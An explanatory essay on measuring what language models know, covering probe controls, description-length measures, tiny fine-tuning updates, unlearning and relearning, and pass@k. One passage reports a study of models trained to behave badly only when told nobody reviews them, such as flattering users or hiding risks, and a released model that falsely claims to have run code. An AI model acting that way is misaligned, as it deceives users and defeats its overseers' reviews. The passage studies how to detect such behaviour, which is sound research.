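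Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell whether a probe is reading information from a model or memorizing the labels it was trained on. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to identify parts of speech. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random labels, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same label wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

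A simple linear probe identified 97.2 percent of the parts of speech and 71.2 percent of the random labels. A larger probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could memorize almost any labels, so its success is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, and recommend probes with high selectivity. Shrinking the larger probe's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

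Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluated probes by the number of bits needed to send the labels instead of by accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's internal states, but only Alice has the labels. Alice sends Bob the first few labels uncompressed. Both then train identical probes on these labels, and Alice uses her probe's probabilities to encode the next batch. They retrain after every batch until Bob has all the labels. The total is small if the probe learns from few examples, which it can do when the internal states reflect the labels in a simple way.

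In ELMo's first layer above the input, a probe scored 97.5 percent on parts of speech and 91.9 percent on random labels, a fairly small difference. But sending the parts of speech took 96 kilobits, and the random labels took 515. At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, yet they took far more bits. Voita and Titov tried ten kinds of probe there. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but the parts of speech took fewer bits with all ten.

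*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a control but objects that random labels are too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so the best program for the control task only memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts as probes, which scored 74.5 percent on random labels. Selectivity would rank this method as the worst tested, though the paper's other evidence suggested it was the best. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A model's internal states usually reveal which word it is reading, which is enough to look up that word's random label.

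Researchers still use both methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents random labels as the standard check on probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tagging. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length, as does *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which has much of the same text.

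Some newer work designs its controls around the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore also shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. This seems better than labeling words at random, because it removes the shortcut and leaves the rest of the task unchanged.

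### Answers that a model ranks first but doesn't give

A probe may also find the right answer when the model's own output is wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and compute

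K = share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

The full definition averages K over all phrasings of the question. By this definition, a model knows a fact perfectly if K is 1.

External scores use only the probabilities of the model's outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. For an internal score, they trained a linear probe to judge answers from the model's internal states. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

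The researchers tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They left out questions about capitals because capitals are too easy to guess. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model graded the answers. For 64 percent of the questions, the correct answer from the database was not among the model's answers, so the researchers added it.

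Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different facts, using questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired the correct answer to each question with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They chose these examples so that the probe would learn to compare answers, since a probe trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts might only learn to detect whether the model knows the subject.

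The internal score was higher than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. It exceeded the best external score by 40 percent on average, by 57 percent for Gemma and by only 14 percent for Llama. Llama's gap was small because asking it whether an answer was correct worked fairly well. The size of the gap therefore depends on which external methods are tried. Gekhman and colleagues did not optimize their prompts, and better ones might bring out some of the hidden knowledge.

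One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent, and it never produced the database's answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. The list contained two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by their probability put three pairs in the right order, asking Gemma to judge the answers got five right, and the probe got all eight.

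For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Yet for 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. For 7.2 percent of all questions, this was true and the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

Luck is unlikely to explain this. Gekhman and colleagues' counts for the spouse questions imply roughly 200 different answers per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. But the experimenters supplied a lot of information by adding that answer to the list. Picking one name out of 200 takes about 7.6 bits, compared with about 33 for picking one person out of the world's 8.2 billion. The probe shows that the model can recognize the answer, which requires much less information than producing it.

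The style of the answers could also have helped the probe. The correct answers in its training data exactly matched database entries, as did the answers the experimenters added, while the wrong answers were whatever the model had produced. The probe may therefore have partly learned what a database entry looks like. Gekhman and colleagues report no test with random weights or random labels. A simple check would be to add the name of another person's spouse from the same database, which the probe should not rank first.

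The hidden knowledge was of limited practical use. The models were right 21.2 percent of the time when they chose the most probable token at each step. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent, and would have raised it to 32.0 percent if the samples had always included the correct answer. A perfect judge choosing among the samples would have reached 44.3 percent, but the models may have produced many of those additional correct answers by guessing.

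If an answer disappears when the questioner doesn't know it, the questioner supplied it. If an answer can still be recovered when the model's weights are random, it came from the prompt or the probe. These comparisons can show where an answer came from, but not whether a model would use what it has stored when nobody prompts for it or reads its internal states. When asked about the Volvo B58, Gemma usually says that BMW makes it. That is evidence against a claim that Gemma can answer such questions, but it is less reassuring if the hidden fact is dangerous, because a change to the weights might bring it out.

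## Experiments that measure how much fine-tuning must add

Researchers have tried to distinguish elicitation from teaching by measuring how much information fine-tuning had to supply. If a change of a few hundred bits makes a model that fails at school mathematics good at it, the change probably didn't contain the mathematics.

### Excess description length

Voita and Titov counted the bits Alice needs to send Bob a set of labels when both train identical probes as the labels are sent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the model itself. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model and the same questions, and both train their copies on each answer as soon as she sends it. By the end, Bob has all the answers and can produce the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

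Some of the bits that Alice sent improved the model, and others described details that the model still can't predict after training. To separate the two, Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

excess description length = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + ... + ℓn) − n·L

Here ℓi is the codelength of answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average codelength for the answer to a new question.

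Suppose two models each train on eight multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, which takes 2 bits per answer, and both end up needing 0.25 bits for a new answer. They differ only in their progress between those two points.

| Bits to send answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8 |
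| Fast learner | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

Each final model would need 2 bits for eight new answers, so the excess is 6 bits for the slow learner and 1.75 bits for the fast one. Comparing the two models' scores before and after training would not distinguish them. The fast learner behaved as if it already had the ability and training only had to identify the task.

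In one of several simplified cases from Donoway and colleagues, the labels are random, so the training answers give no information about new ones. With k options, a model that keeps guessing needs log2 k bits for every answer, both during training and afterward, so the excess is zero. Memorizing the training answers doesn't raise the excess, because L refers only to new examples. The excess can become negative if memorization makes the model confidently wrong about new questions.

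In another case, a single example removes many bits of uncertainty. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules for answering yes/no questions, and only one of them answers "yes" to a particular question. If the answer is "yes", the learner can discard 1,023 rules, gaining 10 bits. Alice also needs 10 bits to send that answer, because the learner gave it a probability of 1/1,024. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of case to reject the idea that a yes/no label can supply at most one bit. They are right about one surprising label, but such labels are rare, and a learner can't expect a yes/no label to supply more than one bit on average.

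Elicitation can need very little information because a model may only have to choose among a few things it can already do. In an example from the paper, a model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example is enough to show which kind of answer the user wants.

A rule that applies only to rare questions contributes little to the excess. If it saves one bit on 1 percent of questions, it lowers the final average by 0.01 bits. A small excess on a broad test can therefore hide a large improvement in one narrow subject, which is a problem if that subject is dangerous.

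Teaching often takes many examples to show results. If a task involves 100 equally common concepts and examples arrive at random, a learner needs about 519 examples on average to see every concept at least once. New examples become more useful as the learner fills in the gaps, so the excess per example can rise before it falls. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall from the start under elicitation. It can also fall early when a model is learning an answer format, such as beginning with "The answer is", so they recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself.

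Their experiments support these predictions. With shuffled labels, the excess fell to nearly zero. In a more direct test, they taught models a skill, such as multiplication written in operator notation, before training them on a task that required it. Training on the task had previously looked like teaching, but now it looked like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence because the researchers knew which models had the skill. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 study using the same measure, finds the same contrast in several model families and on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, with elicitation sometimes taking only one example.

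An excess near zero is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that learns nothing also has an excess near zero. The measure also depends on the training procedure, since an inefficient procedure uses more bits for the same improvement. It applies only to supervised training, in which the model learns from given answers. Donoway and colleagues add that the measure doesn't capture knowledge "in any philosophical sense", because a model can predict answers well by exploiting superficial patterns.

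### Task complexity

Researchers can also limit how much information fine-tuning adds by letting it change only a few of the model's parameters, or numerical weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a companion study from 2025, did this with parameters chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and one with every parameter fine-tuned. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. The study presents its counts as upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same with fewer.

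A prompt or a few training examples might also do the same job with fewer bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all these methods on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length. They define a task T as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. For a target score δ,

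C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T,

C(T, δ|θ) = the same length when the program may also read the model θ.

The information the model holds about the task is C(T, δ) − C(T, δ|θ). This extends K(x) − K(x|θ) to tasks, allowing for many acceptable answers and for scores below 100 percent.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted a precise version of the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that models learn almost everything they know in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches them which style and format to use. In the new terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks have high complexity without the model and low complexity with it. They found no principled cutoff for "low", so they measured how the best achievable score rises with program length.

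Because nobody can compute these shortest lengths, the researchers wrote actual programs and counted their bits. Some programs contain a compressed prompt. Others contain compressed training examples, which the program decompresses with the model and then uses to fine-tune it. The longest contain an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights. The bit count excludes the model itself and all Python libraries. Prompts gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

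On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the pretrained models initially solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2 percent. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale of quality. The models needed more information to follow detailed instructions, reaching their best scores only with programs of about 1.25 megabytes.

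Vergara-Browne and colleagues also repeated the measurements on models with random weights, much as Zhong and colleagues did with BERT. The best result for Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 67.6 percent with pretrained weights and 1.1 percent with random ones, so the programs depended heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining. The comparison doesn't give a value for C(T, δ), because a shorter program that reaches the same score might not use this kind of network. They acknowledge that they can't estimate this quantity well, so they can't directly measure how much information a model holds about a task.

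Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made the necessary programs much shorter. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, post-training also raised the best score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent.

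Later training seems to have made existing abilities easier to reach in this case. But the post-training data for both models included the training problems from GSM8K and from the instruction-following benchmark, so the weights may already have contained some of the information that a program would otherwise have had to supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that this could partly explain the effect.

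### An update of 26 bytes

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank the update much further. An ordinary adapter trains extra matrices for many layers of a network. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, uses the existing weights and fixed random numbers to define a few possible directions of change, and trains only how far to move in each direction. Layers can share these trained numbers, so 13 of them can adjust the whole network. At 16 bits each, they total 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

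The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer. The model scored 76 percent on GSM8K before this training. Training 13 parameters raised the score to 91 percent with reinforcement learning and 83 percent with supervised training. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95 percent with reinforcement learning and 84 percent with supervised training.

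Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the model must learn under each method. Supervised training teaches it to reproduce every detail of a worked solution's wording, including many that have nothing to do with getting the right answer. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, all of it about correctness. An update limited to 208 bits can hold few details of wording.

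The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two starting scores. In its table of results across several benchmarks, the same 7-billion-parameter model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 percent after training with 13 parameters. In that table, 76.0 percent is the score of a 3-billion-parameter model. The table takes its starting scores from another paper and covers models trained on harder problems, so the test conditions may differ. But if the starting score is 88.2 percent, the improvement is 3.6 points instead of 15, and supervised training made the model worse. The broader result doesn't depend entirely on which starting score is right. In the same table, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 parameters, compared with 55.2 percent when all 7.6 billion were trained.

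Although the update is only 26 bytes, finding it also took a lot of computation. One training run on GSM8K goes through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 graded attempts. For each size of update, the researchers tried seven learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters, and ran each rate with three random seeds, for about 1.9 million graded attempts. Choosing the best of the seven learning rates adds little information, at most 2.8 bits.

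### From a small update to prior knowledge

An update of b bits can increase the information a model holds about anything by at most about b bits, regardless of how long the update took to find. If a model with a 208-bit (26-byte) update can do something that takes far more than 208 bits to specify, then nearly all of that information was already in the original weights. For example, word problems require a large vocabulary and many everyday facts, such as how many eggs are in a dozen, which can't all fit in 26 bytes. This only partly supports the conclusion that a model already knew how to do whatever a small update enables it to do.

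The argument is weaker for tasks with short descriptions. A rule for sorting a list might take only a few hundred bits to write down, so an update of that size could teach the rule to a model that lacked it. Ruling this out would require showing that the task is complex without the model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't measure.

Having information is also different from being able to use it. The product of two secret primes determines both primes, for example, but finding them from it can be impractical. A small update might supply a missing step that makes a slow or unreliable method practical. Repeated sampling tests more directly whether reinforcement learning adds ability in this sense, because it can show whether the original model sometimes solves the same problems. Morris and colleagues offer a simpler theory for their result, which is that the model may already have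 had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

All of these measurements are upper bounds, since a shorter program or a smaller update may exist that nobody has found. They are therefore useful mainly when researchers find a small update that works, which proves that a small one is enough. If they don't find one, the model may still have had the ability, because the search may have been poor.

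Whether a capability is "easily elicited" in practice also depends on what the search requires. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the final program, not the procedure that produced it. Someone with the finished 26-byte file could get the improvement at once, while someone without it would need training problems, a way to grade answers and enough computing power. Both the size of the file and the resources needed to find it matter to developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

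A small update may also bring out memorized answers instead of an ability to reason. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved. The researchers mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, though differences in design could also explain the gap. If a model had memorized the benchmark, its weights would contain the answers, but its score would be weak evidence that it could solve new problems. The size of the update doesn't show whether it brought out memorized answers or an ability to reason.

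Comparing the model with one known to lack the ability would strengthen the inference. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made such comparisons for behaviors that a model shows only in certain situations. They trained five models to misbehave when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the responses. One flattered users, for example, and another failed to mention obvious risks. Five control models had no such hidden behavior. The researchers tried ten methods of provoking the misbehavior through prompts but couldn't tell the two groups apart with any of them.

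The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 450 open examples of the behavior while updating only 5 percent of the parameters. For all five behaviors, the model that already had the behavior showed more of it than its control did. With too few trainable parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behavior and the difference disappeared. The update therefore has to be too small to teach the behavior from scratch but large enough to draw on what the existing weights already encode.

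Kane and colleagues also tested a released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Updating 5 percent of the adapter's parameters produced 64 percent as much of this behavior as updating all of them did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model. This comparison is less conclusive than the one with matched controls, because some behaviors may be harder to learn for reasons other than being absent from the model. In the earlier experiments, all five models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already had this hidden habit. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other auditing methods under realistic conditions.

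### Recovering facts after an attempt to remove them

Fine-tuning can also test whether a model still holds information after unlearning, which developers use to remove private information, copyrighted text or dangerous instructions without pretraining the model again. If the model stops giving the answers, the information may be gone or only harder to reach. Recovering the facts by fine-tuning on them doesn't show which happened, because the fine-tuning may have taught them again.

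Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem by controlling what the new training contains instead of how large an update it makes. They count a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had lost this fact would have the same weights, apart from random variation in training.

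The researchers collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into two sets, T and V. They applied an unlearning method to both sets, retrained the model on T and then tested it on V. Because T contains no information about the answers in V, any facts in V that the model recovers must still have been in its weights, however thorough the retraining. Retraining on T can recover facts in V because unlearning often teaches the model a general habit of withholding answers, which practice at answering the questions in T can undo.

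Deeb and Roger tried several unlearning methods. One trained the model to make the unwanted text less probable, another disrupted the model's internal activity when it read about the subject, and a third trained it on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining on T restored most of the lost accuracy on V, so the methods had mainly hidden the information.

The results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods prevented most of these facts from coming back. Tests that use recently taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for facts from pretraining.

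The birthdays also allowed a control that is hard to run with real facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. It answered at most 31.2 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The same control for famous events would require a model whose pretraining had left them out.

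Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed why this control matters. They took a model released before TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, and trained it on questions about some of the benchmark's invented authors. Its answers about other invented authors improved significantly, although it couldn't have known anything about them. The questions must have shared patterns that made the answers easier to guess. Without the control, someone could have mistaken this improvement for recovered knowledge.

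Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests with optimized prompts. Another team had used a 100-token prompt to raise an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 percent on a test of fewer than 1,300 biology questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding the correct answers would take about 1,430 bits, so the prompt had enough room for them, but that doesn't mean it contained them. The team had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, which reveal little about the rest, although the optimization also used the original model, which still had the knowledge.

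In their own experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the answers to the biology test and used that copy to optimize a prompt on seven of the questions. The prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, though this one may also have helped the model use biology it already knew. They recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may supply. They also recommend testing in several formats. With the other team's method, accuracy was 53.9 percent when the unlearned model chose a letter and 26.3 percent when it had to write out the answer.

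Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) later examined what makes hidden facts come back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, they made a model unlearn the names of some invented authors, then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. Retraining on questions about the same authors' birthplaces and occupations brought back few of the names, while retraining on similarly worded questions that asked for other authors' names brought back many more. This fits the idea that unlearning had suppressed a type of answer, since learning another author's name would not help the model produce the full name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Fewer names came back when the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning.

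Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test and found that standard unlearning methods still allowed much of the knowledge to return. They conclude that this happens because unlearning mainly changes the patterns of internal activity that vary most across the removed material, and retraining quickly reverses those changes. Methods that concentrate on weaker patterns considerably reduced the recovery but didn't eliminate it.

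*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a stronger result for its own method. The researchers made a model unlearn five topics, retrained it on two of them, and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. This low recovery doesn't prove that the rest of the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden.

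## Experiments with repeated sampling

A model that fails a problem on the first try may solve it on the hundredth. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is right. Several groups have used this measure to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Their conclusions depend on how strongly one correct answer in hundreds of attempts supports the claim that a model can solve a problem.

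### Why pass@k tends to 1

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the problems.

Because nobody knows p exactly, researchers usually draw n samples, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that k samples chosen at random from the n would include at least one correct one. For example, if one of 256 samples is correct, the estimate of pass@64 for that problem is 25 percent.

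Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, tends to 1 as k grows if a single attempt has any chance of success. If that chance is p, the probability that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks toward zero. Even when p is one in a million, at least one of ten million attempts succeeds 99.995 percent of the time. A model that only enumerates answers can therefore approach a perfect score as k grows.

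When answers are short, a few hundred random guesses can be enough to find the right one. One set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used has only 30 different answers. Someone who drew 256 answers at random from that list would find the right one 99.98 percent of the time, because the probability of missing it in every draw is (29/30)^256, or 0.017 percent. Checking 256 answers against the answer key can supply up to 8 bits of information, and picking one answer out of 30 takes only log2 30, or 4.9 bits.

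On these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100 percent with 8,192 attempts, but this is not evidence that it understands probability. A low success rate can even be evidence against a model. If a model picks the right answer from 30 possibilities only once in 256 attempts, it does worse than random guessing, and by the earlier accounting it supplies log2(30/256), or −3.1 bits.

### A maxim from 2020

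When OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new, one of its early users proposed the maxim that sampling can prove that a model knows something, but not that it doesn't. GPT-3 often failed with one prompt and succeeded with another, so a failure could be the fault of the person who wrote the prompt.

The claim that a model may have information it fails to produce has held up well. With optimized prompts, BERT produced facts it had seemed to lack. For some questions, a ranking based on Gemma's internal states put the correct answer first, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

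The maxim's claim about success was reasonable for how people used GPT-3 in 2020. Choosing the best of five poems supplies at most 2.3 bits of information, far too few to turn random letters into a poem. But the claim fails for short answers and large k, as the probability problems show. A better version would be that a success is evidence of knowledge only if a guesser with the same number of attempts would probably have failed.

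### How coverage grows

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, their name for the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Coverage rose steadily with more samples for nearly every model and task. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27 percent coverage with one sample to 57 percent with 10,000 on MATH, a set of fairly difficult mathematics problems.

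However, all eight Pythia models solved none of the programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Another likely reason is that many mathematics problems have a small number as their answer, which a model can guess, while a program has to pass a series of tests. The researchers didn't check Pythia's reasoning, so the 57 percent may include many lucky guesses.

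In a check of a much better model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on grade-school problems from GSM8K, 96 of 105 solutions with the right final answer used sound reasoning. On the problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 of 15 did.

Three of the other four solutions were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct happened to produce this wrong answer, so the problem counted as solved. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced it in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem in the test that it was marked as failing.

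Using coverage to measure success also assumes that somebody can pick out the correct sample. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose an answer without the answer key, by taking the most common one or using another model to score the samples. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from solving 40.5 percent of the problems to 41.4 percent.

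Programming is different because programmers often have tests to check a solution. On a benchmark of real programming issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt per issue and 56 percent with 250, and a programmer with the same tests could have identified the working solutions. For 11.3 percent of the issues, however, the tests sometimes gave different results on the same code.

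The shape of a coverage curve comes mostly from the hardest problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the share of unsolved problems in a whole benchmark often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. Both can be true when success rates vary across problems. If every problem has a success rate of 50 percent, about 1 in 1,000 will remain unsolved after ten attempts. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing k times is 1/(k + 1), which is about 9 percent after ten attempts and 1 percent after a hundred.

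Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this slow decline occurs when enough problems have success rates close to zero, and they confirmed the pattern for Pythia on 128 mathematics problems. At large k, a difference between two models therefore depends almost entirely on problems that both nearly always get wrong, which are also the problems where luck matters most.

### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's abilities?

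In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks final answers or tests code. They reasoned that if this training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) cannot solve in any number of attempts.

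For mathematics, they compared base and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, the 2024 edition of a difficult American competition. They also tested two models on programming and one on mathematics problems with pictures. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples.

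The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Raising the trained model's temperature to vary its outputs more closed only part of the gap.

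Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of them. They support this by measuring perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average codelength per token. Solutions written by a trained model had low perplexity under the base model, so they were quite predictable to the base model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because it comes from only two problems. One difficult step can also have little effect on the average. If a solution of 1,000 tokens contains a step the base model would take once in a million samples, that step adds only 0.02 bits to the average.

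A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, those with a success rate below 5 percent. The base model solved 25 of these and produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with a sound chain for 23. On AIME24, the base model had a sound chain for 5 of 6 such problems, after the researchers set aside one unclear case, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6.

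This check is good evidence that the base models' rare successes on GSM8K were not just luck. The evidence for AIME24 is much weaker because it comes from only six problems.

Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that even uniformly random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution with an "astronomically large k", and they consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic by comparison. Random sampling won't realistically produce a whole solution in that many attempts, but it can sometimes produce a correct final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly would get 6 percent of the problems right with 64 attempts per problem and 64 percent with 1,024.

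By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every k. Worked solutions can supply far more information than a reward for a right answer, so they are a more plausible way to teach a model something it lacks.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues replied with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, so that rare successes don't raise the score.

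Suppose model A solves each problem on half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. On pass@10, A scores 99.9 percent and B still scores 50. On Cover@0.8, A scores zero and B scores 50. Pass@k therefore favors a model that sometimes solves many problems, and Cover@τ with a high threshold favors one that reliably solves fewer.

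The two measures are closely related. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights

k(1 − τ)^(k−1).

As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to thresholds near zero. For k = 256, the average threshold under these weights is about 0.4 percent.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on problems that differed from the training set. Before training, it solved 14.9 percent of the test problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1 percent in at least four fifths. After training with GRPO, a widely used method that compares each solution's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem, the figures rose to 22.7 and 12.0 percent. The best method they tested, which is designed to keep the model's outputs varied, reached 33.6 and 23.3 percent.

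A high threshold excludes random guessing. According to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), a random guesser who answers a question with five options ten times has about a one in ten million chance of being right every time. The chance of being right at least once is 89 percent. But a threshold doesn't exclude a fixed habit. A model that always picks the third option will be right every time on about a fifth of the questions.

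The Cover@τ results don't contradict the main claim of Yue and colleagues, who also found that training makes models more reliable. Dragoi and colleagues show that the base model's lead at large k may mean little. Determining whether the lead is meaningful requires looking at how the base model gets its answers.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

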